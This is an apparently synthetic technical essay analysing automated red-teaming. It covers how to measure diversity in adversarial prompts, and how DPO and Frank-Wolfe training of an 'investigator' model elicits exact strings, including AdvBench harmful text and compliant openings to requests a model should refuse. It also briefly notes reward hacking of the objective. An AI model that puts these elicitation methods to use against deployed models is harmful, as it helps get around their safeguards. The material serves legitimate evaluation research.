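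Pooling prompts for different goals can make an investigator's prompts look more diverse than they are. With ten goals and ten prompts for each, only 450 of the 4,950 pairs of prompts share a goal, so an investigator that used one template for everything would look diverse because the goals are diverse. Computing distances separately for each goal, then averaging over the same list of goals for every investigator, avoids this problem. *There are Levels to It* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2025) partly addresses it by averaging within topic groups. The paper's method scores 0.92, against 0.72 or less for the earlier methods tested, but a topic can contain several goals, which may account for some of the distance.

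Song and colleagues remove the goal from the prompt embeddings. They fit a transformation after which no linear predictor can identify a prompt's goal, although they acknowledge that nonlinear traces may remain. Of the ten methods they tested on one benchmark, Jailbreak-R1 ranked second for diversity when prompts for all goals were pooled, but eighth after the correction. Their own method rose from joint fifth to first. On this benchmark, it also ranked first by the ordinary distance between prompts for the same goal.

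A string and a description are never quite the same goal, but pairing each description with a string that satisfies it at least keeps the subject constant. This avoids comparing a set of encyclopedia sentences with a set of personality traits.

### Counting families

Labels come closest to the question of how many ways of prompting an investigator uses. A person or a model assigns each prompt to a family, and the shares $s_k$ of the families can then be summarized in a concentration index:

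$$C=\sum_k s_k^2$$

$C$ equals 1 when all prompts belong to the same family and $1/m$ when $m$ families are equally common, so $1/C$ works as an effective number of families. It gives rare families less weight than the entropy-based effective number does. In the embedding example above, $D$ is $d(1-C)$ for families of unequal size.

The measured diversity depends on the list of families. Song and colleagues used seven broad strategies in training and a separate list of 397 narrow ones for evaluation, and prompts that all fall under one broad strategy could span dozens of the narrow ones. If a family is missing from the list, its prompts go uncounted or get the wrong label. Labeling models also make mistakes, so Song and colleagues required theirs to support each label with a quotation of at least 15 characters from the prompt. This catches invented quotations but not labels that misinterpret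 real ones. During training, they discarded between 0.7% and 1.7% of labels because the quotation was not in the prompt.

### When the measures disagree

In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained a model to write adversarial prompts and recorded several of these measures over 24 rounds. The mean embedding distance between prompts for the same goal fell by about half, from 0.211 to 0.109. The 3-gram distance, taken over the first 120 words of each prompt, barely changed, staying between 0.98 and 1.04 times its starting value of 0.95.

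The 3-gram distance began near its maximum of 1, where prompts share almost no phrases. Tava observes that the prompts converged in their openings, which 3-grams are bad at detecting. If two fifty-word prompts share a four-word opening, they have only 2 of their 48 3-grams in common, and the distance falls from 1 to 0.98. The steady 3-gram distance is therefore weak evidence that the prompts stayed diverse.

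Embedding distance could have overstated the loss, though, because the prompts also grew longer, from an average of 221 characters to 311. To check this, Tava used a ratio of distances:

$$\text{retained diversity}=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

where $d_b(u)$ is the mean embedding distance between prompts for goal $b$ after $u$ rounds of training. At the end the ratio was 0.552. Comparing only prompts of similar length raised it to 0.68, so length seemed to account for more than a quarter of the loss. On a freshly generated set of prompts from the same model, however, the adjustment only raised the ratio from 0.52 to 0.54. Most pairs fell into the longest length band, which leaves little to base the adjustment on, and the first estimate has an uncertainty interval from 0.54 to 0.83. How much of the decline comes from length remains unclear.

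Family labels and embeddings also gave opposite results in one of Tava's earlier runs. The concentration index fell from 0.400 to 0.277, equivalent to a rise from 2.5 to 3.6 effective families, while the mean embedding distance between prompts with the same family and goal fell from 0.208 to 0.130. Both results can be correct, because the model was spreading its prompts more evenly over families while the prompts within each family became more alike. An auditor who wants to try different kinds of prompt would care more about the first change, if the automatic labels are reliable.

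Judging by the same records, the goal's effect on embeddings varies a great deal between studies. Before training, Tava's prompts for different goals were only 10% farther apart than prompts for the same goal. In the comparison by Song and colleagues quoted above, prompts with different goals but the same strategy were nearly twice as far apart as prompts with the same goal but different strategies. Song and colleagues used different embedding models and a different way of writing the prompts, either of which could explain the difference.

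### Successful prompts and coverage

A model that wrote random sentences would score well on entropy, n-gram distance and embedding distance without eliciting anything. Diversity among all prompts therefore differs from diversity among the prompts that work, which is usually lower. In Tava's earlier runs, successful prompts were closer together than the full set in all 72 comparisons. When Song and colleagues began giving prompts credit for being different even if they didn't work, embedding diversity rose from 0.26 to 0.32, but success on the first attempt fell from 67% to 41%.

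Restricting a diversity measure to successful prompts can leave few goals to measure. Calculating a distance requires at least two successful prompts for the same goal, and in Tava's comparisons the number of goals that met this condition ranged from 5 to 92 out of 96. Averages from different stages of training therefore cover different sets of goals.

A count of distinct successful strategies avoids distances altogether, but an investigator with more successes has more chances to show a new strategy. Song and colleagues correct for this with rarefaction, a method that ecologists use to compare the number of species in samples of different sizes. If $N$ prompts succeed and $N_k$ of them use strategy $k$, the expected number of distinct strategies in a random selection of $x$ successes is

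$$\sum_k\left[1-\binom{N-N_k}{x}\Big/\binom{N}{x}\right]$$

They estimate this by averaging over 80 shuffles of the successes. At equal numbers of successes, their method's successful prompts contained 1.6 to 2.0 times as many of the 397 strategies as those of the most effective earlier method, depending on the target model. Another method, TROJail, had slightly higher embedding diversity than theirs on the same benchmark (0.366 against 0.363) but fewer strategies at every number of successes where the two could be compared. The two measures may disagree partly because embedding diversity was computed over all prompts, while strategies were counted only in successful ones. The count also includes every strategy present in a successful prompt, whether or not it contributed to the success.

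Song and colleagues call this strategy coverage. Coverage in the stricter sense, the share of the distinct ways of producing a behavior that a set of prompts reaches, is

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{distinct working routes found}}{\text{distinct working routes that exist}}$$

Coverage is the number of strategies an investigator succeeds with divided by the total number that work on the target model. The list of 397 strategies can't serve as that total, because some of them may never work on that model and others that work may be missing from the list. An investigator that succeeds with 40 strategies has 80% coverage if 50 work and 20% if 200 work. Researchers can't tell from the prompts how many strategies work, so they can calculate coverage only when they know the working strategies beforehand, for instance because they built them into the target model.

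## What training on exact strings finds

In Li and colleagues' experiment on web text, the experimenters already knew one natural prompt for each target string, because each string is Llama 3.1 8B's own greedy continuation of a 64-token opening from FineWeb, a large public collection of web pages. If an investigator writes only copying prompts for these strings, it has missed at least one other prompt that works.

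### Learning to predict the prompt

The investigator starts as a copy of the same model and first learns, from other pairs of opening and continuation, to predict the opening. The ideal outcome of this supervised fine-tuning would already solve the problem. Write $P_{\text{web}}(x)$ for how often the opening $x$ occurs on the web and $g(x)$ for the target model's greedy continuation of it. The investigator that fits the pairs best is

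$$p^*(x\mid y)=\frac{P_{\text{web}}(x)\,\mathbf{1}[g(x)=y]}{\sum_{x'}P_{\text{web}}(x')\,\mathbf{1}[g(x')=y]}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. This investigator would write only prompts that work, in the proportions in which they occur on the web.

Real training falls far short of this. A long continuation almost never occurs twice in the data, so the investigator trains on a single opening for each one and has to generalize from similar pages. For the red panda passage, Li and colleagues show a prompt that discusses a zoo's most popular animal and ends by calling the red panda a mammal. The prompt is fluent and on topic, but the target model could continue it in many ways.

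### Choosing the better prompt

In the second stage, one round of DPO favored whichever of two candidate prompts gave the string the higher log-probability, $\log p_m(y\mid x)$. This stage did not give the investigator the original openings, so it rewarded prompts resembling them only if those prompts scored well.

Li and colleagues also sampled the candidates in a way that favored common kinds of prompt. They used a temperature of 0.8, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and discarded the least likely tokens, which together held about a tenth of the probability. They chose these settings to keep stray characters out of the prompts.

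They ran the same two stages on 574 strings from AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful text, with the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as the target. Here they fine-tuned the investigator on 110,163 opening messages from real chatbot conversations, paired with the target's replies. DPO used 5,000 strings that a language model wrote to imitate the benchmark, and ran for up to 15 rounds. A string counted as a success if the best of 25 prompts made the target output it exactly under greedy decoding.

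| Strings | Measure | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | Log-probability, average prompt | −1.229 | −0.922 |
| Web text | Log-probability, best of 25 prompts | −0.844 | −0.621 |
| Web text | Entropy | 0.897 | 0.400 |
| AdvBench | Success, best of 25 prompts | 2.6% | 98.8% |
| AdvBench | Entropy | 0.354 | 0.107 |

In both experiments the prompts became more effective and less varied. On web text, the gain from choosing the best of 25 prompts also fell from 0.39 to 0.30, as one would expect if the prompts had become more alike.

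The web-text figures are almost certainly averages per token. If −1.229 were the total for a string, a typical prompt from the fine-tuned investigator would have a 29% chance of producing a whole passage word for word, which the zoo article is very unlikely to do. If the figures are per token, DPO raised the typical probability of each token from 29% to 40%, or from 43% to 54% with the best of 25 prompts. At 54% per token, a prompt would produce a 20-token string about four times in a million. DPO therefore improved the investigator on web text, but most of its prompts there were still far from reliable, while its AdvBench prompts nearly always worked.

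The entropy figures also look like averages per token. If so, a fall from 0.897 to 0.400 reduces the effective number of 64-token prompts per string from about $10^{25}$ to about $10^{11}$. That still leaves many prompts, and only reading some of them can show whether they work in the same way.

### What the prompts look like

After DPO, the investigator's prompt for the red panda passage restates most of the passage nearly word for word, including the animal's native range, its genus and family, and the sentence about the giant panda. The prompt contains no instruction to repeat the passage, since this version of Llama only continues text. Having most of the passage in its context makes the target model more likely to produce it again.

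Even here, copying is an imperfect solution. The target string starts in the middle of the animal's measurements, with the word "Long", but the copying prompt ends with a complete sentence about the bear family. Nothing in the prompt makes "Long" a likely next word. A natural opening would end with a number of feet or centimeters, so that "Long" came next. The copying prompt presumably loses some probability on the first few tokens and regains it over the many that follow.

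In other runs, the prompts explicitly ask the model to copy the string. Li and colleagues give the example of a prompt that says "repeat after me" and then quotes the string "most inexhaustible source of magic". They report that some DPO runs, but not all, mainly produce prompts of this type. On AdvBench, the prompts they print from the investigator after DPO also ask the model to copy.

They attribute the loss of entropy on web text to repetition, and they plot how much of the string the prompts repeat at different stages of training. However, the repetition rate doesn't determine which family a prompt belongs to, because a natural opening for an article about red pandas will also share phrases with the passage. Copying is therefore hard to distinguish from continuation when the prompt contains half of the string.

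### Why copying wins

The investigator sees the string before it writes the prompt, so it can copy the string into the prompt. Suppose the red panda passage contains ten places where, after a natural opening, the target model would choose this exact wording only half the time. The probability of the passage is then at most $1/2^{10}$, or about 0.1%, even if every other word is certain. A prompt that contains the passage makes the exact wording more likely in all ten places. If it raises each probability to 98%, their combined probability is 82%.

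The web-text strings are greedy continuations, so each token was the most probable one after the original opening. But the most probable token may have a probability of only 30% or 40% when the text could reasonably continue in many ways, so the original opening can produce the string under greedy decoding and still score worse than a prompt that copies the string.

Copying is also easier to learn. To write a natural opening for the red panda passage, an investigator needs to know something about red pandas and about how the target model writes encyclopedia articles. Copying requires neither of these. One template works for every string, so each time a copying prompt succeeds, the investigator becomes more likely to use copying for the other strings.

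The AdvBench results fit this explanation. Li and colleagues trained a second investigator with 1 billion parameters, an eighth the size of the first, and it succeeded on 100% of the strings, compared with 99% for the larger one. A task that required detailed knowledge of the target model would probably have favored the larger investigator. The similarity between the training strings and the benchmark may have helped both investigators, although a template that works for any string would depend little on that similarity.

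This matters only because language models tend to repeat what is in front of them. Li and colleagues mention this "repetition bias in transformers" in passing but don't test it. *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent evidence from a search for questions that lead a small model to a given short answer. Several of the methods compared produced gibberish, and the model often answered with a name that appeared in it. A jumble of tokens ending in "Ferrari" drew the answer "Ferrari", and another ending in "Václav Adams" drew "Václav Adams". Neither was the target answer, so the model was copying without being asked to. These are a handful of printed examples, so they don't show how common such copying is.

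The log-probability reward probably lets a kind of prompt that is uncommon among web-page openings take over after a single round of DPO, because a prompt can earn a higher reward without copying the whole string. The fine-tuned investigator's openings already share some words with the string. Among five candidates, the one that shares a few more will often score highest, and training can then move towards longer overlaps.

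### Were there other prompts to find?

The two experiments support different conclusions about why the prompts became less diverse. In the web-text experiment, the experimenters started from a natural prompt for each test string, so a natural prompt always exists. The shift towards copying must therefore come from the reward and the training method, which favor copying over natural prompts that also work.

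AdvBench offers no such guarantee. The test strings come from a benchmark and not from the target model's own replies, and developers train chat models to avoid text of this kind. After fine-tuning on ordinary chat messages, the investigator's best prompts produced only 2.6% of the strings. An investigator that mostly writes natural messages might fail because it is badly trained, but it might also fail because hardly any natural message leads to these exact words. In the second case, copying is most of what the objective admits, and a better training method would have little else to find. (Li and colleagues' later rounds of training, which penalize earlier prompts, bear on this question.)

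### What a successful copy reveals about the target model

A target model can repeat the red panda passage from its prompt without knowing anything about red pandas. A simple control would be to use the same template with a false version of the passage that calls the red panda a close relative of the giant panda. If the model repeats the false version just as reliably, its first success was no evidence of what it believes or would write on its own.

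An auditor learns more from a natural opening. If the target model reads only that the red panda is a small mammal two feet long, then names the right genus and family, those facts must come from its training. The prompt also shows a situation in which the model produces them, which auditors usually want to know.

Copying can be informative. A developer may want a chat model to refuse to output certain text even when a user dictates it, and a successful copy shows that the model fails to refuse. Li and colleagues trained prompts against Llama 3.1 8B and then tried them on other models. The prompts worked for 75.8% of the AdvBench strings on the larger Llama 3.3 70B, but for only 9% to 12% on the 2024 models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models evidently differ in how readily they repeat such text. But this is one finding about each model, and 574 successful strings mostly just confirm it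 repeatedly.

An exact string is also a poor substitute for a behavior. In another experiment, Li and colleagues tested whether the model would comply with requests it should refuse, using the first words of a compliant answer as the target string. Rewarding the string alone allowed reward hacking, so they added a judge to check that the response was harmful. Even so, the 1-billion-parameter investigator made the opening words almost certain, with a log-probability of −0.0019, while its success rate on the behavior was 84%. The target model could start with the required words and then not comply.

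### Too many rounds of DPO

The AdvBench strings are very different from the replies in the fine-tuning data, so the investigator needed several rounds of DPO before its prompts worked well. Li and colleagues tracked the strings' log-probability over these rounds, starting from two fine-tuning datasets. The log-probability rose at first, but after too many rounds it could fall sharply, and the investigator began to produce gibberish.

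They attribute this to DPO training on data whose entropy had by then collapsed. The current investigator generates the candidate prompts in every round, so once it has converged on one way of asking for a copy, its candidates for a given string are nearly identical and nearly all of them work. If one prompt gives the string a probability of 99.9% and another 99.8%, DPO trains on this trivial difference as though the first had worked and the second had failed.

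The DPO formula suggests how this could end in gibberish. Training increases the gap $s(x^w)-s(x^l)$ between the winner and the loser, and it can do this by making both less likely, as long as the loser falls further. Two nearly identical prompts share most of their tokens, so an update that lowers one is likely to lower the other. The lost probability may go to text that appeared in neither prompt. Since each round takes the current investigator as its reference model, the KL penalty only discourages departures from the previous round, not from the fluent language the investigator started with. Li and colleagues call their explanation likely but don't report a test of it, and this more detailed mechanism is also untested.

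They avoided the breakdown by running up to 15 rounds and keeping the one with the best elicitation score. This prevented gibberish but did not preserve variety. The investigator with an entropy of 0.107 worked almost perfectly, so its prompts had narrowed well before the breakdown, and the success rate alone would not have shown it.

### How many natural prompts does one string have?

Each test string had at least one natural prompt, the original opening of its web page. Research on recovering prompts from a model's output offers some evidence about whether each string had many.

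Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different inputs to a transformer language model produce different internal activations. In billions of comparisons across six models, they found no two inputs with the same activations, and they give an algorithm that recovers the exact input from them. Output text contains much less information than the activations. Under greedy decoding, each token shows only which option ranked first, so prompts that produce different activations can still lead to the same string.

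Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, measured how often this happens. They fed random inputs of one to three tokens to a model with 33 million parameters and then searched for an input that would reproduce the output. Some of the inputs that matched the text were not the original:

| Length of output in tokens | Matching inputs that were not the original |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98.2% |
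| 5 | 78.6% |
| 10 | 48.8% |
| 25 | 15.0% |
| 50 | 0% |

Longer strings thus narrow down the prompt, but the zero at 50 tokens is weak evidence about the red panda passage. This model's vocabulary allows only about $10^{14}$ three-token inputs, whereas Li and colleagues allowed prompts of up to 128 tokens, so vastly more prompts could produce the same text. The search also recovered the original input for only about 17% of the 50-token outputs, so it could have missed alternatives too. And the inputs were random tokens, so a match was rarely a prompt that a person would write. Copying cannot explain the matches at 10 or 25 tokens, because three tokens are too few to hold the output.

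Nando Tezoh and colleagues looked for natural prompts directly by sampling questions $x$ for an answer $y$ in proportion to $p_m(x)\,p_m(y\mid x)$, the posterior that results when both weights in Li and colleagues' objective equal 1. Their sampler starts from a question written by a model trained on reversed text. It repeatedly replaces, inserts or deletes a token or two, and accepts or rejects each change by a rule that makes the samples follow the posterior in the long run. For the answer "Roger Federer", which originally belonged to a question about Wimbledon titles, the sampler found a question about an award for the best men's player of 2018. Without $p_m(x)$, the search found gibberish that often made the answer more probable than the original question did.

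So a short string can have several natural prompts, but the samples were less reliable than the original questions. In two of the four main examples, the model gave a different answer from the intended one, such as Lewis Hamilton instead of Sebastian Vettel. The sampler also accepted only about 2% of its proposed changes, so its final question may depend heavily on where it started. Copying the answer into the question was not a problem here, because the model used as the prior was trained on ordinary quiz-like questions and gave low probability to questions that contain their own answers.

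For longer text, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, trained a model to predict each token from the ones after it, using text generated by the target model, a small version of Qwen3. Given one response about how to learn competitors' prices, the trained model produced seven different prompts, including the original and one asking which tactics a company could use to discover a competitor's pricing strategy. They then gave the target model reconstructed prompts for 100 test cases and concluded that varied prompts led to very similar responses.

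Their scores support this for meaning but not for wording. On similarity in meaning, the new responses averaged 88.1 against the original responses, slightly above the 86.1 for the reconstructed prompts against the original prompts. On exact match, the responses scored 61.8 and the prompts 64.8. When the investigator misses the original prompt, the target model tends to produce a response with much the same meaning in different words. A judge with a description of the content could accept such a response, but it would fail under an exact-string target.

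## Penalizing strategies that earlier rounds found

On web text, one round of DPO moved the investigator towards repeating the string, although every test string also had a natural opening. To counter this, Li and colleagues train several investigators one after another. Each new investigator gets a lower reward for prompts that the earlier ones were likely to write, which pushes it towards different prompts. The final result is a mixture of all the investigators. They call the method Frank-Wolfe training, after an optimization algorithm that Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956.

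### The algorithm

Let $q_i$ be the investigator from round $i$, and $\bar p_i$ the mixture after that round. Round 1 is ordinary DPO, so $\bar p_1=q_1$. Each later round has three steps:

1. The investigator writes several candidate prompts for each string $y$, and each candidate $x$ receives the score
$$u_i(x)=\log p_m(y\mid x)-\lambda\log\bar p_{i-1}(x\mid y)$$
2. DPO trains on pairs of candidates, with the higher score as the winner. The result is $q_i$.
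3. The new investigator joins the mixture:
$$\bar p_i=(1-\eta_i)\,\bar p_{i-1}+\eta_i\,q_i$$

The step size $\eta_i$ sets the newcomer's share. With $\eta_i=1/i$, all rounds end up with equal shares.

The penalty subtracts a multiple of a prompt's log-probability under the earlier investigators. Since a log-probability is never above zero, the penalty acts as a bonus, which grows as the prompt becomes less likely under those investigators and nearly disappears for a prompt they would almost always write.

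The mixture keeps the saved investigators as separate networks. To sample from it, we pick one at random and use it to generate the prompt. To compute the penalty, we run the prompt through every earlier investigator and average the probabilities, so the computation grows with each round. Because the averaging comes before the logarithm, a prompt that is likely under only one earlier investigator still gets only a small bonus. If one of three investigators gives it a probability of 80% and the others almost none, the average is 27%, and with $\lambda=0.5$ the bonus is only 0.7.

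### Two rounds on one quotation

The string "most inexhaustible source of magic" comes from a line in a Harry Potter film that begins "Words are, in my not-so-humble opinion, our". Here are three possible prompts for it, with invented numbers and $\lambda=0.5$:

| Prompt | Log-probability of the string | Share of round 1 prompts | Score in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Repeat after me", then the string | −0.1 | 80% | 0.0 |
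| The beginning of the film line | −0.7 | 0.1% | 2.8 |
| A general question about magic | −15 | 0.1% | −11.5 |

In round 1 only the log-probability counts, and the request to repeat the string wins every comparison. In round 2 the request gets a bonus of 0.1 and the beginning of the film line gets 3.5, so the film line now ranks above the request. The general question also gets 3.5, but that isn't enough to make up for how rarely it produces the string.

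A rare prompt overtakes a common one when the ratio of their success rates exceeds the ratio of their probabilities raised to the power $\lambda$. At $\lambda=0.5$, a prompt that is 100 times rarer overtakes the common one if it succeeds more than a tenth as often.

Suppose the round 2 investigator writes the beginning of the film line 60% of the time and the request to repeat 1% of the time. With equal shares, the mixture then contains about 40% requests to repeat and 30% beginnings of the film line. Both now get a small bonus, and the request to repeat is slightly ahead again. Another kind of prompt that still makes up only 0.1% of the mixture would beat both in round 3 if it produced the string about 5% of the time. If no candidate does this, round 3 will favor the request to repeat again.

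The bonus has no upper limit. Gibberish that the earlier investigators would write once in $10^{15}$ prompts gets a bonus of 17, enough to beat all three prompts in the table even if it produces the string only once in a million attempts. DPO limits this effect by comparing only prompts that the investigator actually writes and by keeping the new investigator near a reference model.

### Where the penalty comes from

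The penalty follows from the objective that Li and colleagues started with, which rewards a distribution $p$ over prompts for success, entropy and fluency. Write $r(x)$ for $\log p_m(y\mid x)$. The cross-entropy $H(p,p_m)$ in the fluency term equals $H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_m)$, so the objective can be regrouped:

$$J(p)=\underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\,r(x)+(\beta_1-\beta_2)\,H(p)}_{F(p)}-\beta_2\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_m)$$

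Now mix a small share $\eta$ of a new distribution $q$ into the current mixture $\bar p$. The derivative of $-p\log p$ is $-\log p-1$, so to first order

$$F\big(\bar p+\eta(q-\bar p)\big)\approx F(\bar p)+\eta\sum_x\big(q(x)-\bar p(x)\big)\big[r(x)-(\beta_1-\beta_2)\log\bar p(x)\big]$$

The constant $-1$ drops out because $q$ and $\bar p$ both sum to 1. Only the part with $q$ matters for choosing the new investigator. With the KL term kept in its exact form, the new investigator should maximize

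$$\sum_x q(x)\big[\log p_m(y\mid x)-\lambda\log\bar p(x\mid y)\big]-\beta_2\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_m),\qquad \lambda=\beta_1-\beta_2$$

This objective is a reward with a KL penalty, which DPO can handle. On web text the weights were 0.6 and 0.1, which gives the $\lambda$ of 0.5 that Li and colleagues report. DPO matches the objective only loosely, because it keeps the investigator close to an earlier version of itself rather than to the target model.

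The original Frank-Wolfe algorithm would also linearize the KL term. The best $q$ would then be a single prompt, because a linear function of a distribution is largest when all the probability is on the highest-scoring item. *Boosting Variational Inference With Locally Adaptive Step-Sizes* (2021) addresses the same problem in statistics, when approximating a complicated distribution with a mixture built one component at a time. It adds an entropy term so that no component shrinks to a point. Its rule for choosing the next component is similar to the one here, favoring components that are close to the target distribution and different from the current mixture.

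### What repeated rounds converge to

If each round reached the optimum of its own objective, the new investigator would be

$$q_i(x)\;\propto\;p_m(x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x)/\beta_2\big)\,\bar p_{i-1}(x)^{-\lambda/\beta_2}$$

The mixture stops changing when the new investigator equals it. Setting $q_i=\bar p_{i-1}=p$ and solving gives $q^*$, the best distribution for the original objective. Frank-Wolfe training is therefore a different way to reach the same optimum, which favors variety only as much as the original entropy term does. In the earlier example with four families of one prompt each, copying had 99.7% of the probability at that optimum under the web-text weights. If training ran until the mixture settled, copying would return to that share, so some of the variety in a mixture of only a few rounds may come from stopping early.

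The first penalized round can also overshoot. If round 1 reached its optimum, then $\log q_1(x)$ is $r(x)/\beta_2+\log p_m(x)$ plus a constant. The score in round 2 is therefore

$$u_2(x)=\Big(1-\frac{\lambda}{\beta_2}\Big)r(x)-\lambda\log p_m(x)+\text{constant}$$

With $\lambda=0.5$ and $\beta_2=0.1$, the coefficient of $r(x)$ is −4, so round 2 would reward prompts for being worse at producing the string. Real training would not go to this extreme because it stops far short of the optimum. But the calculation shows why success is likely to fall in round 2, and why a very concentrated first round is a poor basis for a penalty.

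*Boosting Variational Inference* (2017) shows that this kind of algorithm needs only rough solutions to each step for its error to shrink in proportion to $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of components. But the theory offers little assurance about what four rounds of DPO will achieve, because such proofs need conditions that an investigator hardly meets. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) explains that an earlier analysis required the densities to stay above some minimum, since otherwise $\log\bar p$ can become arbitrarily negative. An investigator that copies gives most other prompts a probability close to zero.

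### Results on web text

Li and colleagues ran four rounds on the web-text strings:

| Investigator | Average prompt | Best of 25 prompts | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 (DPO) | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Round 2 | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
| Round 3 | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
| Round 4 | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| All four combined | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

Round 2 overshot, and its average prompt scored worse than that of the fine-tuned investigator, which scored −1.229 before any DPO. If the entropies are per token, round 2 chose among the equivalent of 13 equally likely tokens at each step, compared with 1.5 in round 1 and 2.5 for the fine-tuned investigator. Fluency also fell in round 2, so part of that entropy is probably incoherent text rather than a wider range of useful strategies. Over the next two rounds, most of the lost success returned and entropy fell by more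 than half.

The combined model had the best score, −0.528, when only the best of 25 prompts counted. If the score is an average log probability per token, the typical probability of each token rose from 54% with DPO alone to 59%, which makes a 20-token string about six times as likely. The average prompt from the mixture was worse than the average DPO prompt, so the gain came from having different prompts to choose from. If the score came from 25 draws from the mixture, each round contributed only about six prompts per string, yet together these did better than 25 prompts from any single round. The best prompts for different strings must then have come from different rounds. The gain is better evidence of useful variety than the entropy is, because extra wordings that worked equally well on the same strings would not have produced it.

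The prompts for the red panda passage changed too. The round 1 prompt restated the passage. The round 2 prompt begins with threats to wildlife, lists common names, size and weight like an entry in a field guide, and ends in the middle of a measurement, "(2-3 ft." The round 3 prompt reads like a news report on a genetic study and also stops after a measurement in feet. Both endings lead naturally into "Long", the first word of the target string. Neither prompt mentions the animal's genus, its family or the giant panda, so the target model would have to supply those facts.

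Li and colleagues also compared how much of the string the prompts repeat. Repetition rates differed between rounds, and the mixture covered the whole range. Li and colleagues print no red panda prompt from round 4, but that round's success and entropy were the closest to round 1's. By then only a third of the mixture came from round 1, so the penalty on copying had weakened, and round 4 may have partly returned to copying.

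### Step sizes and the number of rounds

The Frank-Wolfe algorithm usually uses $\eta_i=2/(i+1)$, which gives more weight to recent rounds. After four rounds the shares are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, compared with 25% each for $\eta_i=1/i$. Li and colleagues tested both and found that equal shares gave a better overall objective value and more diversity, but slightly lower success and fluency.

The table above suggests a small difference in the opposite direction. Weighting its rows by 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% raises the mean entropy from 1.43 to 1.49 and lowers the average log-probability from −1.150 to −1.156. The reported difference may come from longer runs, where later rounds have lower entropy, so giving them more weight makes the mixture less diverse.

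One such run on web text lasted nine rounds. Success and fluency dropped in round 2 and then climbed, while entropy jumped and then slowly declined. Little changed after about four rounds. The paper describes this as convergence, which the theory allows for, since a new investigator has nothing to add at the optimum. But training would also level off if the investigators had stopped writing new kinds of prompts, because a prompt family that never appears among the candidates can't win a comparison, however large its bonus would be. The plateau therefore doesn't show that the mixture has found most of the prompt families that work.

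### Why the penalty needs an early checkpoint

On AdvBench, where each Frank-Wolfe round contained up to 15 rounds of DPO, Li and colleagues found that the best-scoring version sometimes had such low entropy that penalizing its prompts had little effect. So they based the penalty on the version after the second DPO round, which used much the same strategy with more varied wording.

The problem arises because the penalty depends on the probability of an exact prompt. Suppose the final version writes a particular request to copy in 90% of its prompts, and a variant that differs by two words in one of every million. At $\lambda=0.5$, the variant gets a bonus of almost 7, so the next investigator can escape the penalty by changing two words. If the early version writes the original 1% of the time and the variant 0.5%, their bonuses differ by only 0.35. The penalty then applies to both wordings,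 and a prompt has to differ more to gain much.

With this fix, the algorithm no longer quite matches its derivation, where the same mixture supplies both the penalty and the final prompts. The fix also covers only wordings to which the early version assigns reasonably high probability, so a request to copy in a style that this version would never use still gets the full bonus.

Li and colleagues report these results for the two AdvBench tasks. The second task's target strings are the opening words of compliant answers to 50 requests.

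| Investigator | Strings: success | Strings: entropy | Requests: success | Requests: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 (DPO) | 98.8% | 0.107 | 98% | 0.299 |
| Round 2 | 95.3% | 0.483 | 88% | 0.287 |
| Round 3 | 97.6% | 0.644 | 80% | 0.394 |
| Round 4 | 98.1% | 1.697 | 86% | 0.551 |
| All four combined | 97.7% | 3.416 | 98% | 2.079 |

On the strings, every round succeeded at least 95% of the time, and entropy rose with each round. DPO alone already came close to the maximum success rate, so more variety could hardly have improved it. On the requests, $\lambda$ was 2.0, four times its value for the strings, yet entropy was slightly lower in round 2 than in round 1. Success fell by 10 to 18 percentage points in the later rounds, while the combined model matched the first round.

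### Checking the combined entropies

The rise in entropy looks largest in the bottom rows of these tables, but those figures don't fit together. Suppose a mixture draws from round $i$ with probability $w_i$, and $H_i$ is the entropy of that round's prompts. The entropy of the mixture must satisfy

$$\sum_i w_i H_i\;\le\;H(\text{mixture})\;\le\;\sum_i w_i H_i+H(w)$$

where $H(w)$ is the entropy of the choice of round. *Estimating Mixture Entropy with Pairwise Distances* (2017) gives both bounds and notes that the mixture reaches the upper one when its components don't overlap. The lower bound applies when all the rounds write the same prompts with the same probabilities. As *On the Entropy of General Mixture Distributions* (2026) puts it, the amount above the lower bound is the information that a sample carries about which component produced it.

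For four equal shares, $H(w)$ is $\ln 4\approx1.39$. The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms; with logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and $H(w)$ is 2. Unequal shares can give a somewhat higher maximum. The largest value for any choice of shares is $\log\sum_i e^{H_i}$ in nats, or the same expression with 2 in place of $e$ and logarithms to base 2 in bits. The tables then imply these limits:

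| Experiment | Mean of the four rounds | Maximum, nats | Maximum, bits | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 1.432 | 3.13 | 3.65 | 1.432 |
| AdvBench strings | 0.733 | 2.31 | 2.86 | 3.416 |
| AdvBench requests | 0.383 | 1.77 | 2.39 | 2.079 |

The web-text entropy figure equals the plain mean of the four rounds to three decimal places. It can't be the exact entropy of the mixture, because the two would match only if all four investigators were identical, and two of them have entropies of 0.400 and 2.578. Averaging is correct for the string's log-probability, where the mean of the four rounds is the reported −1.150, but for entropy it omits the increase that comes from differences between the rounds.

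If the figures are entropies of whole prompts, the mixture of the four rounds could have up to 1.39 nats more than the reported value. If they are averages per token, as seems likely, that difference is spread over the length of the prompt and adds at most 0.02 nats per token for a 64-token prompt. Four rounds whose strategies had no overlap would then score at most 1.45, while four rounds with the same strategy could score 1.43. In that case, the entropy reported for web text, even if corrected, can barely show whether the rounds found different families.

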